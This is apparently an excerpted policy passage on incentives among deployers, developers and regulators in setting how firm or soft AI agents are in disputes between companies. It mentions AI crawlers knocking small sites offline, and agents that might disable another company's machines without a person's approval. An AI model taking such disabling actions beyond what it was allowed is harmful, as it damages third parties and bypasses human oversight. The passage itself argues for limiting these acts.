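
Agents can cause harm that nobody intended. Piche and colleagues describe AI crawlers, programs that collect training data, all downloading from small code-hosting sites at once and knocking some of them offline. To the people running those sites, the traffic looked like an attack meant to overload their servers.

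### Who should set the lean?

The deployer, the company that runs the agent, knows most about S and D. The carrier, for example, knows which records it holds, how good its backups are and how its partners usually behave. But it has little reason to count losses that fall on others. If needless firmness loses the carrier 10 and the retailer 15, the break-even point for the two companies together is 25/65, or 38%. Between 20% and 38%, the carrier will choose firmness even though softness would be better for the two together. Making deployers pay for the damage their agents do by mistake would close that gap.

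The developer can see what happens when thousands of copies of a model meet, and only the developer can train them to base their replies on how the other agent behaves. It also has a stake in how each customer configures them, because other agents may attach a reputation to the model itself. Jervis asked whether a reputation for resolve belongs to a leader, a regime or a country, and had no firm answer. If it attaches to the model, one customer's timid settings will attract intruders to all the other customers, and one customer's aggressive settings will frighten everyone's partners. Developers therefore have good reason to limit how far customers can make an agent look weaker or more threatening.

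A regulator could stop the race between developers, which neither can end alone. But it would judge S and D poorly in a particular dispute, and a single fixed threshold would be wrong for most agents. It would be more useful for the regulator to prohibit specific acts, such as disabling another company's machines without a person's approval. The carrier could still block, repair and refuse, and the retailer would have one less reason to strike first. The rule would not bind agents abroad or those that governments use against each other, because no regulator has authority over both sides in those cases.
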